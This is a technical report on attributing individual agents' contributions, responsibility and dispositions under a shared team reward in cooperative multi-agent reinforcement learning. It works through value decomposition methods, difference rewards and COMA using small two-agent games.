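# Attributing behaviour and outcomes to individual agents under a shared team reward

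## One reward for the whole team, and three kinds of claim about its members

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn at once and all receive the same number. This shared team reward depends on what every member did, so it measures how well the team is doing but doesn't show which member earned it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which one agent takes an action that brings in reward while a teammate does something unhelpful, and both get the same score.

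Engineers and investigators still have to make claims about individual members, if only to decide which of five warehouse robots to retrain. Methods for deriving such claims from the team's score differ a good deal in their assumptions and the access they require.

### The standard model of a team

An *agent* is anything that picks actions. At each step the world is in some *state* s (for example, the positions of all the robots and boxes). All the agents pick actions simultaneously, and the list of their choices is the *joint action* a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the joint action, and the team receives a reward R(s, a). This reward depends on the whole joint action, and the model doesn't divide it into parts for the individual actions.

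Agents usually cannot see the full state. Each receives its own observation, keeps a *history* hᵢ of what it has observed and done, and acts by a *policy* πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of each action after that history. Because the agents choose separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. The agents, states, actions, transition probabilities, reward, observations, and either a last step or a discount on later rewards together make up a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) bases its account of cooperative learning on this model.

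The word "cooperative" refers only to the common reward. Footballers who all want their team to win have a common reward. If each of them is paid a bonus for the goals he scores himself, as Du and colleagues suggest, they no longer have a common reward, and a player may shoot when he ought to pass.

The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. The *team value function* Q(h, a) is the expected return if the agents take joint action a after joint history h and then follow their policies. Many attribution methods compare two values of Q at the same history, for joint actions that differ only in one agent's action. The difference is how much switching that agent's action changes the team's expected return.

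That holds if Q is right, and it may well not be. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions after every history, which is nearly ten million. The team will have tried almost none of them, so a neural network has to supply the rest by extrapolation. There is also a less obvious fault. Many methods feed the network the true state in place of the agents' histories, on the theory that more truth can only help. Amato calls this incorrect for partially observable problems, and his example happens to be about credit. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agents can open a door or listen for noisy hints. A value function of the state alone has one value for each position of the tiger. Ten hints in a row leave that value where it was, so listening appears to be worth nothing, and an agent that listened would get no credit for it. (Giving the network the history as well as the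 state removes the bias.)

### Credit assignment and what training adds

*Credit assignment* means dividing a team's reward or value among its members, usually to train them. A single learner faces a version of this problem when it works out which of its past actions earned a reward. A team has to divide the reward across agents as well as across time. Du and colleagues point out that a learner has trouble telling a teammate's exploration from randomness in the environment, and that partial observation makes this worse. One known result is the *lazy agent*. An agent that stands still while its teammates score receives the same reward as they do, which can reinforce standing still.

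Most current methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training the algorithm may use any available information, such as the other agents' policies or the true state, but at execution each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato knows of no formal definition of the idea, and counts as centralised any information or coordination that is unavailable at execution. Some methods learn one value per agent and combine the values into a team value. Others train a central *critic*, a network that estimates Q for the joint action, and use its estimates to adjust each agent's policy. Execution does not require the critic, so someone who receives only the finished agents may have no team value function to query.

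*Parameter sharing* further complicates what counts as an individual agent. All the agents run the same network, and data from each of them trains it. They can still behave differently because they have different histories and because designers can add each agent's index number to its input. But "agent 2's policy" is then the shared network with a 2 in its input, and retraining agent 2 will generally change agent 1 too.

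Shared rewards are also used to train language models. In *CASI* (2026), a training method for models that retrieve documents, one shared model produces the retrieval actions. Each action receives the same score for the run, plus its own offset.

### Contribution, responsibility, disposition

Two movers, Rosa and Karl, carry a piano up three flights of stairs. The piano gouges the wall on the second landing. The customer, who did not see it happen, leaves one tip for the pair.

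"Without Karl the piano would still be in the street" is a *contribution claim*. It is about how much an agent's action or presence changed the team's result, compared with a stated alternative. Karl's contribution to the same afternoon's work depends on that alternative. It is the entire job if he is compared with nobody, but may be zero if he is compared with the stand-in the depot keeps on call.

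"Karl gouged the wall" is a *responsibility claim*, a claim that a particular outcome is due, wholly or in part, to a particular agent. Suppose Karl let go with one hand to answer his phone, and Rosa had decided to take the corner without stopping. Then the gouge is perhaps due to both of them. Settling this requires an account of how this one event happened, and Karl's general usefulness on staircases is irrelevant.

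"Karl is careless" is a *disposition claim*, which describes how an agent tends to act across situations and teammates, including what it prefers. One afternoon with one partner is weak evidence for it. Karl may have been waiting for a call from a hospital that day, and he might never touch a wall again if his partner called out the turns.

Any combination of answers is possible. The man without whom the job fails may also be the one who damaged the wall, and he may still be a careful worker. A learning agent's contribution score applies only to one team and one comparison, so any claim about how the agent would behave elsewhere needs further evidence. People working on learning agents can easily overlook this and describe an agent with a high contribution score as good or cooperative, which is a claim about its disposition.

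### Three small games

The difficulty is easiest to see in games with two agents, a single step and no hidden information. Each agent either acts (1) or does not (0), and the team receives the reward in the table.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Additive game | Both-needed game | Either-suffices game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

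In the additive game, agent 1's action adds 3 to the team reward and agent 2's adds 1, whatever the other does. The both-needed game is like the piano example. The either-suffices game is like two people each setting an alarm clock for the same flight.

Now suppose that a record contains a thousand rounds, that both agents acted in all of them, and that the reward was always 4. If agent 2 had stayed idle, the team would have received 3 in the additive game, nothing in the both-needed game and 4 in the either-suffices game. The record fits all three games equally well, and a million more rounds of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Agent 2's contribution is therefore not identifiable. A claim is *identifiable* when the available data, together with stated assumptions, fix one answer to it.

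A single round in which exactly one agent acts is enough to identify the game, whereas rounds in which neither acts don't help, because all three games then pay 0. Good coordination removes one-agent rounds from the record, so the game is harder to identify from a well-trained team's data. Parameter sharing makes this harder still, because two copies of one deterministic network, with the same history and no index number, always choose the same action.

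The conclusions depend as much on the assumptions as on the data. Suppose agent 1 acts alone in the extra round and the reward is 3. We can then tell from the record alone that agent 2's action was worth 1 to a team in which agent 1 was acting. The conclusion that agent 1's action was worth the other 3 also requires the assumption that the reward table is one of the three above. Without that assumption, the reward for agent 2 acting alone could be any number, since nobody has seen it.

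Even complete knowledge of the table does not settle how to divide reward that depends on several agents together. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the team reward as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the agents, where a subset's term is the reward that the team can obtain only if all the subset's members cooperate. If an idle agent counts as contributing nothing, the additive game has a term of 3 for agent 1, a term of 1 for agent 2 and none for the pair. In the both-needed game, the pair's term is 4 and the individual terms are zero. In the either-suffices game, each agent's term is 4 and the pair's is −4, which keeps the total from reaching 8 but is hard to interpret as a reward for cooperating. No further observation will reveal how much of a pair's term belongs to agent 1. Dividing it requires a convention,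 and the best known is Shapley values, which average an agent's marginal contribution over all orders of assembling the team.

### Three older versions of the problem

Marvin Minsky gave the classic statement of the credit-assignment problem in 1961, for a single machine. A chess program wins a game after perhaps a million internal decisions, and one way to assign credit is to give each decision a millionth of it. Minsky thought this worked only where the parts were sufficiently independent, and that machines built of such parts were correspondingly weak at solving problems. In this report's terms, equal shares suit something close to an additive game. He also discussed a program that tried to write 64-instruction programs by rewarding the individual instructions that had appeared in successful attempts. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. He thought this was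 because credit for a working program can go only to groups of instructions that do a job together. That makes the task something like a both-needed game with many players.

Economists met the same difficulty in firms. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that when a team produces output jointly, finding each member's marginal product (what the output gains from that member's input) may cost so much that employers measure effort instead. A later reply, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, distinguishes this practical difficulty from an impossibility in principle, which arises when the inputs have a synergy. In the both-needed game, which has such a synergy, each agent's marginal product is the full 4 given that the other acts, so the two marginal products add up to 8, but the team has only 4 to divide.

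Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers teams whose members bear the cost of their own effort and where only total output is observable. It shows that no rule that pays out exactly that output can make the efficient efforts (those that maximise output minus the cost of effort) an equilibrium. Efficient effort can be an equilibrium, at least for risk-neutral members, if the rule may leave some of the output unpaid, for instance by giving everyone nothing when output misses its target.

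The reason concerns attribution, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, his notes on the proof. When output falls a little, any of the n members could be the one who slacked, so the rule has to cut everybody's pay. Each cut must be large enough to cancel what that person would have saved by slacking. At the efficient point that saving is about equal to the lost output, so the cuts have to add up to roughly n times the loss. But a rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay only by the loss itself.

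Holmstrom's remedy avoids this problem without identifying the culprit, because it pays either everyone or no one. However, Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that it does not generally work for risk-averse members. He also found that, among rules that always pay out everything the team produces, a "massacre" contract achieves efficiency in the widest range of cases. It punishes all members but one when output is low, also without identifying the culprit.

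Learning agents with a shared reward don't have the conflict of interest in this story. Each agent receives the whole reward, since a number can be copied rather than divided, and the Dec-POMDP has no private penalty for effort, so a lazy agent isn't sparing itself anything. The problem of not knowing who did what still applies, as does the warning that a team can perform at its best under a scheme that never determines what any single member did.

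### What an investigator can get hold of

How much of that ignorance an investigator can remove depends mostly on access.

- **Recorded play** consists of the observations, joint actions and rewards of past runs. An analyst can fit a team value function to it, or use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. It contains no outcomes for joint actions that the team never took.
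- **A simulator** lets the analyst return to a chosen state, change one agent's action and run the world forward again. If the consequences take more than one step to arrive, the analyst also needs the teammates' policies, because the teammates will react to the change. A simulator also makes it practical to retrain a team from scratch under a different rule for dividing credit.
- **Control over team membership** means being able to field the team without one agent, or to put that agent among strangers. This takes agents that still run and an environment to run them in. It does not take the power to rewind to a particular moment.
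- **Logs** are the written record of a run. For a team of language models they hold mostly messages and the calls that the models made to outside tools. Reading them takes no access to the models at all, and after a failure they may be the only evidence left. They usually cover a single course of events, with one joint action at each step and no record of the alternatives.

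## Value decomposition: dividing a team value learned from recorded play

*Value decomposition* estimates a separate value for each agent from recorded play alone. It assumes that the team value can be built from n smaller functions, one per agent, and fits them all at once to the team's rewards, so nobody has to specify individual rewards. Some researchers interpret the fitted functions as the agents' contributions. Whether that is justified depends on how the method combines the functions and on how the teammates behaved in the data.

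### Learning a sum

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced the simplest version, known as VDN. It approximates the team value by a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Each Qᵢ is a neural network whose inputs are agent i's own history and action. Training does the following with each recorded step it uses.

1. Feed each agent's part of the joint action to that agent's network, and add up the outputs.
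2. Compute a target y for the sum. The target is the reward the team received plus γ times the highest team value that the current networks give for the next step. (This is ordinary Q-learning, where an estimate stands in for rewards that haven't arrived yet.)
3. Adjust all the networks a little, so as to shrink the squared difference between the sum and y.

Suppose the two outputs are 1 and 2, and the run ends with a reward of 4. The sum is 1 too low. Both outputs have the same weight in the sum, so training pushes both up equally, regardless of which agent earned the reward. A single step therefore contains no information about how to divide the reward. The division comes from variety across steps, because agent 1's network has to give one value to an action that agent 1 took alongside many different teammate actions.

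Once trained, each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. This maximises the sum, so the agents needn't consult each other. The method needs nothing else from the individual functions, and Sunehag and colleagues do not require Qᵢ to be the expected return for any particular reward. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that each Qᵢ is strictly a *utility function*, because by itself it does not estimate an expected return.

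The learned parts can still look sensible. In a small maze game called Fetch, two agents carried objects back to a base, and the team got 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. Sunehag and colleagues plotted both learned values over time. In general, each agent's value tracked its own scoring events, although the training signal never showed which agent had scored. Agent 2's value, for example, spiked when agent 2 was about to deliver. But Fetch is a favourable case because a single agent completes each scoring event, much as in the additive game, so there is an individual division for the networks to find. Each agent also saw only a few squares around itself, and a network can hardly predict a teammate's delivery without information about it.

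### A formula for the parts

What do the networks learn when no such division exists? Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the answer for one round of fitting. Their Theorem 1 is easiest to follow in the fully observed case, where every agent sees the state s:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (average of y when agent i takes aᵢ) − (n−1)/n × (average of y overall) + wᵢ(s)

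Both averages are over the recorded steps in state s. The first uses only the steps in which agent i took action aᵢ, whatever the other agents did. The last term, wᵢ(s), can take any value, as long as the n agents' terms sum to zero.

Adding up the n agents' averages counts the overall average n times, which is n−1 times too many. The formula corrects for this by subtracting (n−1)/n of the overall average from each agent's average.

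Rashid and colleagues trained VDN, with both agents acting at random, on a two-agent game that pays 0 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B and 1 otherwise. The formula predicts team values of −1.5, 6.5 and 2.5 for these three cases. The trained networks produced −1.87, 6.51 and, for the two mixed cases, 2.31 and 2.33.

At an earlier step, agent 1 chose between entering this game and entering another that always gave a reward of 7. Because VDN estimated this game's value at 6.51 instead of 8, it learned to choose the other game.

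### The level of a value is arbitrary

In a two-agent game that pays 4 whatever the agents do, the formula with the free term wᵢ set to zero gives each agent a value of 2 for either action. Values of 1,000 and −996 would fit the data equally well, because the free term adds to one agent's value what it takes from the other's, so the sum stays at 4 and neither agent changes its choice. Wang and colleagues count the values of 2 and 2 in the method's favour because they hand the whole reward out to the agents, whereas a counterfactual baseline, covered in the next section, would give both agents zero.

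Wang and colleagues conclude that one can ignore the free term, which is right for training. For attribution, the term is a serious problem, because an investigator would like to quote the level of each agent's value ("agent 1 is worth 1,000 to this team"). That level is not identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't help. In a symmetric game, two copies of a shared network that isn't given agent index numbers would have to split the total evenly, but that split comes from the architecture, not the evidence.

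There are fewer ways to divide the team value when agents see different things. If the fit adds an amount to agent 1's value for something only agent 1 can see, agent 2's network lacks the input it would need to subtract the same amount at the right times. But a constant can always shift from one agent's value to the other's, so the levels of their values can't be meaningfully compared.

### The gap between two actions depends on the teammates

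The free term is the same for all of an agent's actions in a given state, so it cancels out of the difference between two actions' values. That difference equals the average team value when the agent took the first action minus the average when it took the second. Under the theorem's assumptions, the data determine this difference.

Here it is for agent 1 in the three small games, as the difference between acting and staying idle.

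| Share of rounds in which agent 2 acts | Additive game | Both-needed game | Either-suffices game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

With uniform play, acting in the both-needed game yields 4 half the time, for an average of 2, and idling yields nothing. In the either-suffices game, acting always yields 4, and idling yields 4 half the time, for an average of 2. Acting therefore averages 2 more than idling in both games, even though the team can get the reward without agent 1 only in the either-suffices game.

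Now let agent 2 act in 90% of the rounds. In the both-needed game agent 1's action pays off nine times in ten, so the gap rises to 3.6. In the either-suffices game it makes a difference only in the remaining tenth of the rounds, and the gap falls to 0.4. Agent 1 is the same agent in both rows of the table, and the rules of each game are the same too. Only the teammate's habits have changed. (In the additive game nothing moves, which is one more reason to expect sensible values in a task like Fetch.)

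*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the uniform-play result for maintenance planning. Two components have failed, and each has its own agent, which can repair it or do nothing. A *series* system runs only if both agents repair, and a *parallel* system runs if either does. Repairs cost c₁ and c₂, and a system that stays down incurs a much larger penalty F. If VDN's fit weights all four joint actions equally, agent 1's fitted value is higher for repairing than for doing nothing by F/2 − c₁ in both systems. Because F is so much larger than the repair costs, VDN has both agents repair in both systems, even though one repair would be enough in the parallel system.

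That result depends on the equal weighting. With F at 10 and each repair at 2, equal weighting gives agent 1 a gap of 5 − 2 = 3. If agent 2 repairs 90% of the time in the parallel system, agent 1's repair prevents a failure only one time in ten, and the gap becomes 1 − 2 = −1. Agent 1 is then better off leaving its component alone, but this doesn't support a general claim that its repairs harm the team.

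### Replacing the sum with a mixing network

VDN's sum misrepresents any game in which the agents' actions interact. QMIX (Rashid et al.) replaces the sum with a *mixing network* that computes the team value from the agents' individual values. All its weights are non-negative, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Separate networks compute those weights from the true state, so the values can combine differently in different states.

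This restriction, *monotonicity*, preserves the useful feature of the sum. If every agent picks its own highest-valued action, the resulting joint action also has the highest estimated team value. This condition is usually called *individual-global-max*, or IGM.

A monotonic mixer can represent both the both-needed and either-suffices games exactly. Suppose each agent has a value of 1 for acting and 0 for idling in both games. The mixer can then compute 4 × max(0, Q₁ + Q₂ − 1) for the both-needed game and 4 × min(1, Q₁ + Q₂) for the either-suffices game. The individual values are identical across the games, and only the mixer differs. The agents don't need the mixer at execution, and Rashid and colleagues note that it may be discarded after training. Someone who has only the trained agents then can't tell which game they were playing.

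The units of each agent's values are also arbitrary in QMIX. Multiplying all of agent 1's values by 1,000 and adding 7 changes no team value and no choice if the mixer undoes both operations before combining the agents' values. The same is true of any transformation that keeps agent 1's actions in the same order. Rashid and colleagues' argument about which functions QMIX can represent requires only that each agent's values order its actions correctly. With QMIX, the data therefore fix at most the sign of the gap between two actions' values, whereas with VDN they fixed its size.

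This happens in real training runs. Bhustali and colleagues trained QMIX on the Climb Game, in which two agents have three actions each and the rewards range from −30 to 11. In the best run, the agents' second actions had individual values of about −5,154 and −5,412, far below any reward in the game, while the other four values lay between −3 and 2. The mixer compressed these values so that every joint action containing a second action got the same team value of −9.54, close to −9.4, the average reward for those five joint actions.

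VDN also failed to find the best joint action in this game, but for a different reason. The team gets a reward of 11 if both agents take their first action, but −30 if one takes its first action and the other its second. The best VDN run estimated the value of the 11-point pair at about −9 and settled on a pair with a reward of 6. It undervalued the first action because the other agent often took a different action in the data.

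### Fuller versions fix less about the individual

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that factorising the team value by monotonic mixing may not be possible in every problem. Rashid and colleagues explain that it fails when an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at that same moment. In the parallel system with repair costs, for example, agent 1 should repair only if agent 2 doesn't.

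QTRAN and QPLEX aim to represent every team value that satisfies IGM, monotonic or not. QTRAN learns two team values, one from an unrestricted network and the other a sum in the style of VDN. The sum must equal the unrestricted value at the best joint action and must not fall below it anywhere else. Enforcing these constraints exactly takes too much computation, so QTRAN uses penalties that push towards them, and Wang and colleagues note that it loses the strict IGM guarantee as a result. QPLEX restates IGM in terms of *advantages*, where an action's advantage is how far its value falls short of the best action's value. According to *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this lets QPLEX represent all the functions that satisfy IGM and no others. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), a paper on communication within teams of language models,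 still reviews the sequence from VDN to QPLEX.

The extra generality is a disadvantage for attribution, because IGM only constrains which of an agent's actions has the highest value. The same team value is compatible with any lower values for the other actions, so even their order may mean nothing.

Some recent work tries to recover the information by making the mixer readable. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, call QMIX's mixer a black box and propose one built from continued fractions, which expand into terms for single agents, pairs and larger groups. They present the weights on these terms as the contributions of individuals and coalitions. In one StarCraft battle of five units against six, the pairs (3, 4) and (3, 5) were firing together at the same enemy and had weights of 3.884 and 3.339. Agent 1 had withdrawn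 with low health and had a weight of 0.552, which they interpret as a sign that it wasn't contributing.

The weights also depend on the scale of the individual values. If every individual value is multiplied by 10 and the mixer compensates, team values and choices stay the same, but each single agent's weight falls tenfold and each pair's a hundredfold, because a pair's term multiplies two values together. Whether pairs outrank individuals is therefore partly an accident of scale. Xu and colleagues support their reading of the weights by showing that it agrees with what the units were visibly doing. This is a weak test, because a wounded unit that retreats may be helping a good deal if it survives to shoot later.

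### When the formula fails, and when the fit diverges

Theorem 1 rests on two assumptions. When the data were collected, the agents must have chosen their actions independently of one another, each giving every action a nonzero probability, and each agent's observation must reveal the state. Wang and colleagues argue that neither assumption is easy to drop, because a general formula without one of them would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems that have no analytical solution.

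Recorded play often violates the first assumption. In the thousand rounds in which both agents always acted, there is no average for idling. If two copies of one network always choose the same action, the record contains only rounds in which both acted or neither did. The fit then determines only that the two agents' gaps add up to 4, so gaps of 4 and 0 fit as well as 2 and 2. A milder form of this problem occurs even when agents choose independently at every moment, because these algorithms usually train on a store of old steps. If neither agent acted much early in training and both did later, their actions are correlated in the store.

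The second assumption is also demanding. Wang and colleagues had to append the true state to every agent's observation to satisfy it in their StarCraft experiments. If an agent sees only part of the state, its value averages over the parts it can't see as well as over its teammates' actions.

Even under both assumptions, the formula describes only one round of fitting, and the next round computes its targets from the result. Wang and colleagues prove that in some fully observed problems, with data from uniformly random play, repeated fitting of a sum diverges to infinity from any starting point. A small change to the either-suffices game shows how this can happen. With uniform data, the fitted sum for "both act" is 5, a quarter more than the true 4. Suppose the game repeats whenever at least one agent acts and ends when both idle. With γ = 0.9, the true value of acting is then 40. Each round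 of fitting replaces the current estimate V with 5/4 × (4 + 0.9V). Starting from zero, the estimates are 5, 10.6, 17.0 and so on, passing 40 in the sixth round and growing without limit. They diverge for any γ above 4/5, the same range as in a two-state example that Wang and colleagues construct. A neural-network VDN also diverged on the two-state example.

Wang and colleagues also prove that if the team keeps collecting data with its current policies and explores rarely enough, a stable solution with the optimal policy exists. When teammates almost always take their preferred action, agent 1's gap approaches 4 in the both-needed game and 0 in the either-suffices game, which are exactly the amounts the team would lose if agent 1 alone stayed idle. A VDN trained on such data can therefore support a claim about real contributions in that team, although the estimate for idling rests on the few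 rounds in which agent 1 idled. Wang and colleagues prove that the full IGM class converges to the optimal value with any exploratory data, provided that observations reveal the state, but its individual values determine only the best action.

### What one agent's value is evidence of

At best, a decomposed value shows which of two actions an agent should prefer in a given situation, assuming its teammates behave as they did in the data. The team value must also be roughly accurate, because errors in it can lead to worse choices, as when agents trained with VDN chose a guaranteed reward of 7 although 8 was available.

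The gap between an agent's values for acting and not acting does not give the agent's share of the outcome. Suppose both agents independently act in 90% of rounds. In the both-needed game, their gaps add up to 7.2, while the team averages 3.24 a round. In the either-suffices game, the gaps add up to 0.8, while the team averages 3.96. The values themselves add up to the fitted team value, but the free term leaves open how that total is divided between the agents. An average over many rounds also cannot establish that a particular agent caused a particular failure.

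Fitted values are even weaker evidence of what an agent wants. Suppose an analyst fits a VDN to another team's record of the both-needed game and finds that agent 2 idles in most rounds, although acting has a gap of 3.6. That gap describes what would benefit the team. Agent 2 may be exploring, lack information it needs, or have learned from a different reward, and the fitted value would be the same in each case. If agent 2 was itself trained with VDN, its learned values do predict its choices, at least after histories like those in training. But those values still come from a reward that every member received, so they are poor evidence of a preference peculiar to agent 2.

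## Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines: replacing one agent's action

Value decomposition averages over what an agent's teammates did in the data. An analyst with a simulator can instead examine a single step by changing one agent's action, keeping the teammates' actions fixed, and recomputing the team's score. This doesn't require the team value to be a sum or monotonic function of individual values.

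Let G(a) be the team's score for joint action a, and let G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) be the score if agent i alone had taken a *default action* cᵢ instead. The *difference reward* of agent i is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

The idea comes from NASA's Ames Research Center. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied how to choose payoffs for the members of a large collection of programs, so that the whole collection does well when each program pursues its own payoff. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* has an early version under the name *wonderful life utility*, which compares the actual world with one in which the agent "had never existed". (In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, the hero sees his town as it would have been without him.)

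### Why the difference helps training

Suppose agent i switches from action x to action y while its teammates' actions stay the same. The subtracted term doesn't contain agent i's actual action, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(y) − Dᵢ(x) = G(a₋ᵢ, y) − G(a₋ᵢ, x)

A switch that raises Dᵢ therefore raises G by exactly the same amount, and this is true for any fixed default.

The team score trivially has this property too, but it is noisy. For example, a team might have 101 agents that each act independently half the time and add 1 to the score when they act. One agent's choice changes the score by 1, while the other hundred agents' choices make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of 5. With idling as the default, the agent's difference reward is 1 when it acts and 0 when it doesn't. In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems*, Agogino and Tumer define *learnability* as the ratio of a score's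 sensitivity to the agent's own actions to its sensitivity to the other agents' actions. They note that difference rewards usually have much higher learnability than the team score.

The subtraction usually reduces noise, but in the both-needed game it removes none, because agent 1's difference reward equals the team reward in every row of the table. The subtraction helps only to the extent that part of the score would be there without the agent.

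Difference rewards can be aligned with G and still leave the team with a poor outcome. If both agents idle in the both-needed game, neither can raise its difference reward by acting alone. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes. If agent 1 acts and an imaginary copy of it can fill agent 2's place, the team would get 4, so agent 1 has a reason to keep acting. This may help training, but it credits agent 1 for the work of a hypothetical team.

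### The rover experiments

Agogino and Tumer tested difference rewards in 2004 on simulated planetary rovers. Ten rovers started near the middle of a plane measuring 100 by 115 units and had 15 steps to observe points of interest. An observation was worth the point's value divided by the squared distance to the rover, and only the closest rover's observation of each point counted. Each rover had its own population of ten small neural networks. For each trial, the rover picked one network, mutated it, scored the result and dropped the worst network.

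The experiment compared three ways of scoring a rover's networks: the team score, the value of everything the rover observed regardless of its teammates, and the difference reward with the rover's removal as the default.

Rovers with difference rewards did more than 200% better than rovers with the team score, and 300% better than rovers scored on their own observations. In a harder version with thirty rovers, and thirty points that moved to random places before each trial, the lead over the team score reached 600%. These percentages compare improvements over random rovers, not raw scores. The raw scores plotted for the harder version all lie between 1,100 and 1,450, so the highest is less than a third above the lowest.

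An individual score can be easy to learn from but still be a poor guide to what helps the team. Rovers that were scored on their own observations learned quickly, but they learned poor behaviour. In the harder version of the task, they tended to head for the same valuable point and leave other points unobserved.

Agogino and Tumer's simplified formula credits the closest rover for its whole observation. A true difference reward would credit it only for the improvement over the next-closest rover's observation, which would count if the closest rover were removed. The two agree only if the next-closest rover would have seen almost nothing. If the experiments used the simplified formula, rovers received too much credit for points that a teammate was also observing.

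### COMA: comparing an action with the agent's own policy

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, made two complaints about difference rewards. They typically require a separate simulation for each agent, and somebody has to choose the default. Their method, COMA, which they tested on StarCraft battles, replaces the simulation with a central critic and the single default with an average:

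Aᵢ = Q(h, a) − Σₓ πᵢ(x | hᵢ) Q(h, (a₋ᵢ, x))

The subtracted sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, the team's expected value when agent i redraws its action from its own policy and its teammates' actions stay fixed. The whole expression is agent i's *counterfactual advantage*.

1. Give the critic the state (or the agents' histories) and the actions that agent i's teammates took.
2. Read off one value for each action available to agent i. A single pass through the network produces all of them.
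3. Weight each value by the probability that agent i's policy gives to that action, and add up the results.
4. Subtract this sum from the value of the action that agent i took.

With five actions each, the critic needs only five outputs per agent instead of one for every joint action.

The average advantage under the agent's own policy is always zero. Call the baseline b. Averaging Aᵢ over the policy gives

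Σₓ πᵢ(x | hᵢ) [Q(h, (a₋ᵢ, x)) − b] = b − b = 0

because the weighted sum of the Q values is b by definition and the probabilities add up to 1. An action can score above zero only if another action the agent might have taken scores below it. So no agent can have a positive average advantage, however valuable it is to the team.

A policy-gradient method multiplies each action's score by the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make that action more likely. Because the action probabilities always add up to 1, these directions cancel when weighted by the probabilities. Subtracting the same number from every action's score therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, though it can make individual updates much less noisy. Before Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, Wolpert and Tumer had proposed a score of the same form, called *aristocrat utility*, but methods that learn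 values ran into a circularity with it because the policy and the utility each depended on the other. COMA avoids this because its baseline contributes nothing to the expected gradient.

### The three games when both agents act

Suppose both agents act in each of the three small games, so the team receives 4. The difference rewards use "not acting" as the default action. Each cell lists agent 1's score, then agent 2's.

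| Game | Difference rewards | Sum of difference rewards | COMA advantages, each agent acts 50% of the time | COMA advantages, each agent acts 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3, 1 | 4 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.03, 0.01 |
| Both-needed | 4, 4 | 8 | 2, 2 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Either-suffices | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The difference rewards add up to the team's reward only in the additive game. In the both-needed game they count the same 4 twice, just as the economists' marginal products did. Each score correctly measures that agent's contribution, because the team would have received nothing if that agent alone had stayed idle. But each is calculated with the other agent still acting, so adding them makes no sense.

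In the either-suffices game, neither agent gets any credit. Each score is again correct, since the team would have lost nothing if that agent alone had idled. But an operator who concluded that both agents were useless and switched them off would lose the entire reward. Similarly, in Moghaddasi's firefighting simulation, two agents that treat the same map cells in the same way each earn zero because repeating a treatment adds nothing. Each agent adds nothing given the other's treatment, although the two together do add something.

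A nonzero difference reward means that the score would have been different but for the agent's action. By this but-for test, neither agent caused the reward in the either-suffices game, which is one reason to use causal models for responsibility claims. *CASI* points out that difference rewards and COMA both evaluate an agent in one fixed context of teammates' actions. Shapley values, another way to divide the reward, also use contexts in which some teammates are missing.

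COMA's advantages in these games are scaled-down difference rewards. If an agent has only two options and acts with probability p, its advantage for acting is (1 − p) × Dᵢ. In the both-needed game, that is 2 when the agent acts half the time and 0.04 when it acts 99% of the time. The more dependable agent's advantage is fifty times smaller, even though its action, its teammate's action and the reward of 4 are the same. When it idles, its advantage is −3.96.

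Giving less credit to actions the policy would have taken anyway is sensible for training, because an agent that already does the right thing 99% of the time has little left to learn from doing it again. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists this as a desirable property when the actions' causal effects are equal. Such credit is suitable for judging whether an action was better than the agent's usual behaviour. It is the wrong measure for deciding which warehouse robot the team could do without, because a robot that never fails would score about the same as one whose actions never matter.

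### Which default?

Changing a fixed default shifts the difference rewards of all of an agent's actions by the same amount, as long as the teammates' actions stay the same. The choice of default therefore matters little for training, apart from its effect on noise. The level of the difference rewards does have a meaning once the analyst has named the default, whereas in value decomposition it was arbitrary. In the three games, both agents' difference rewards become zero if the default is to act, because each agent's action is then compared with itself.

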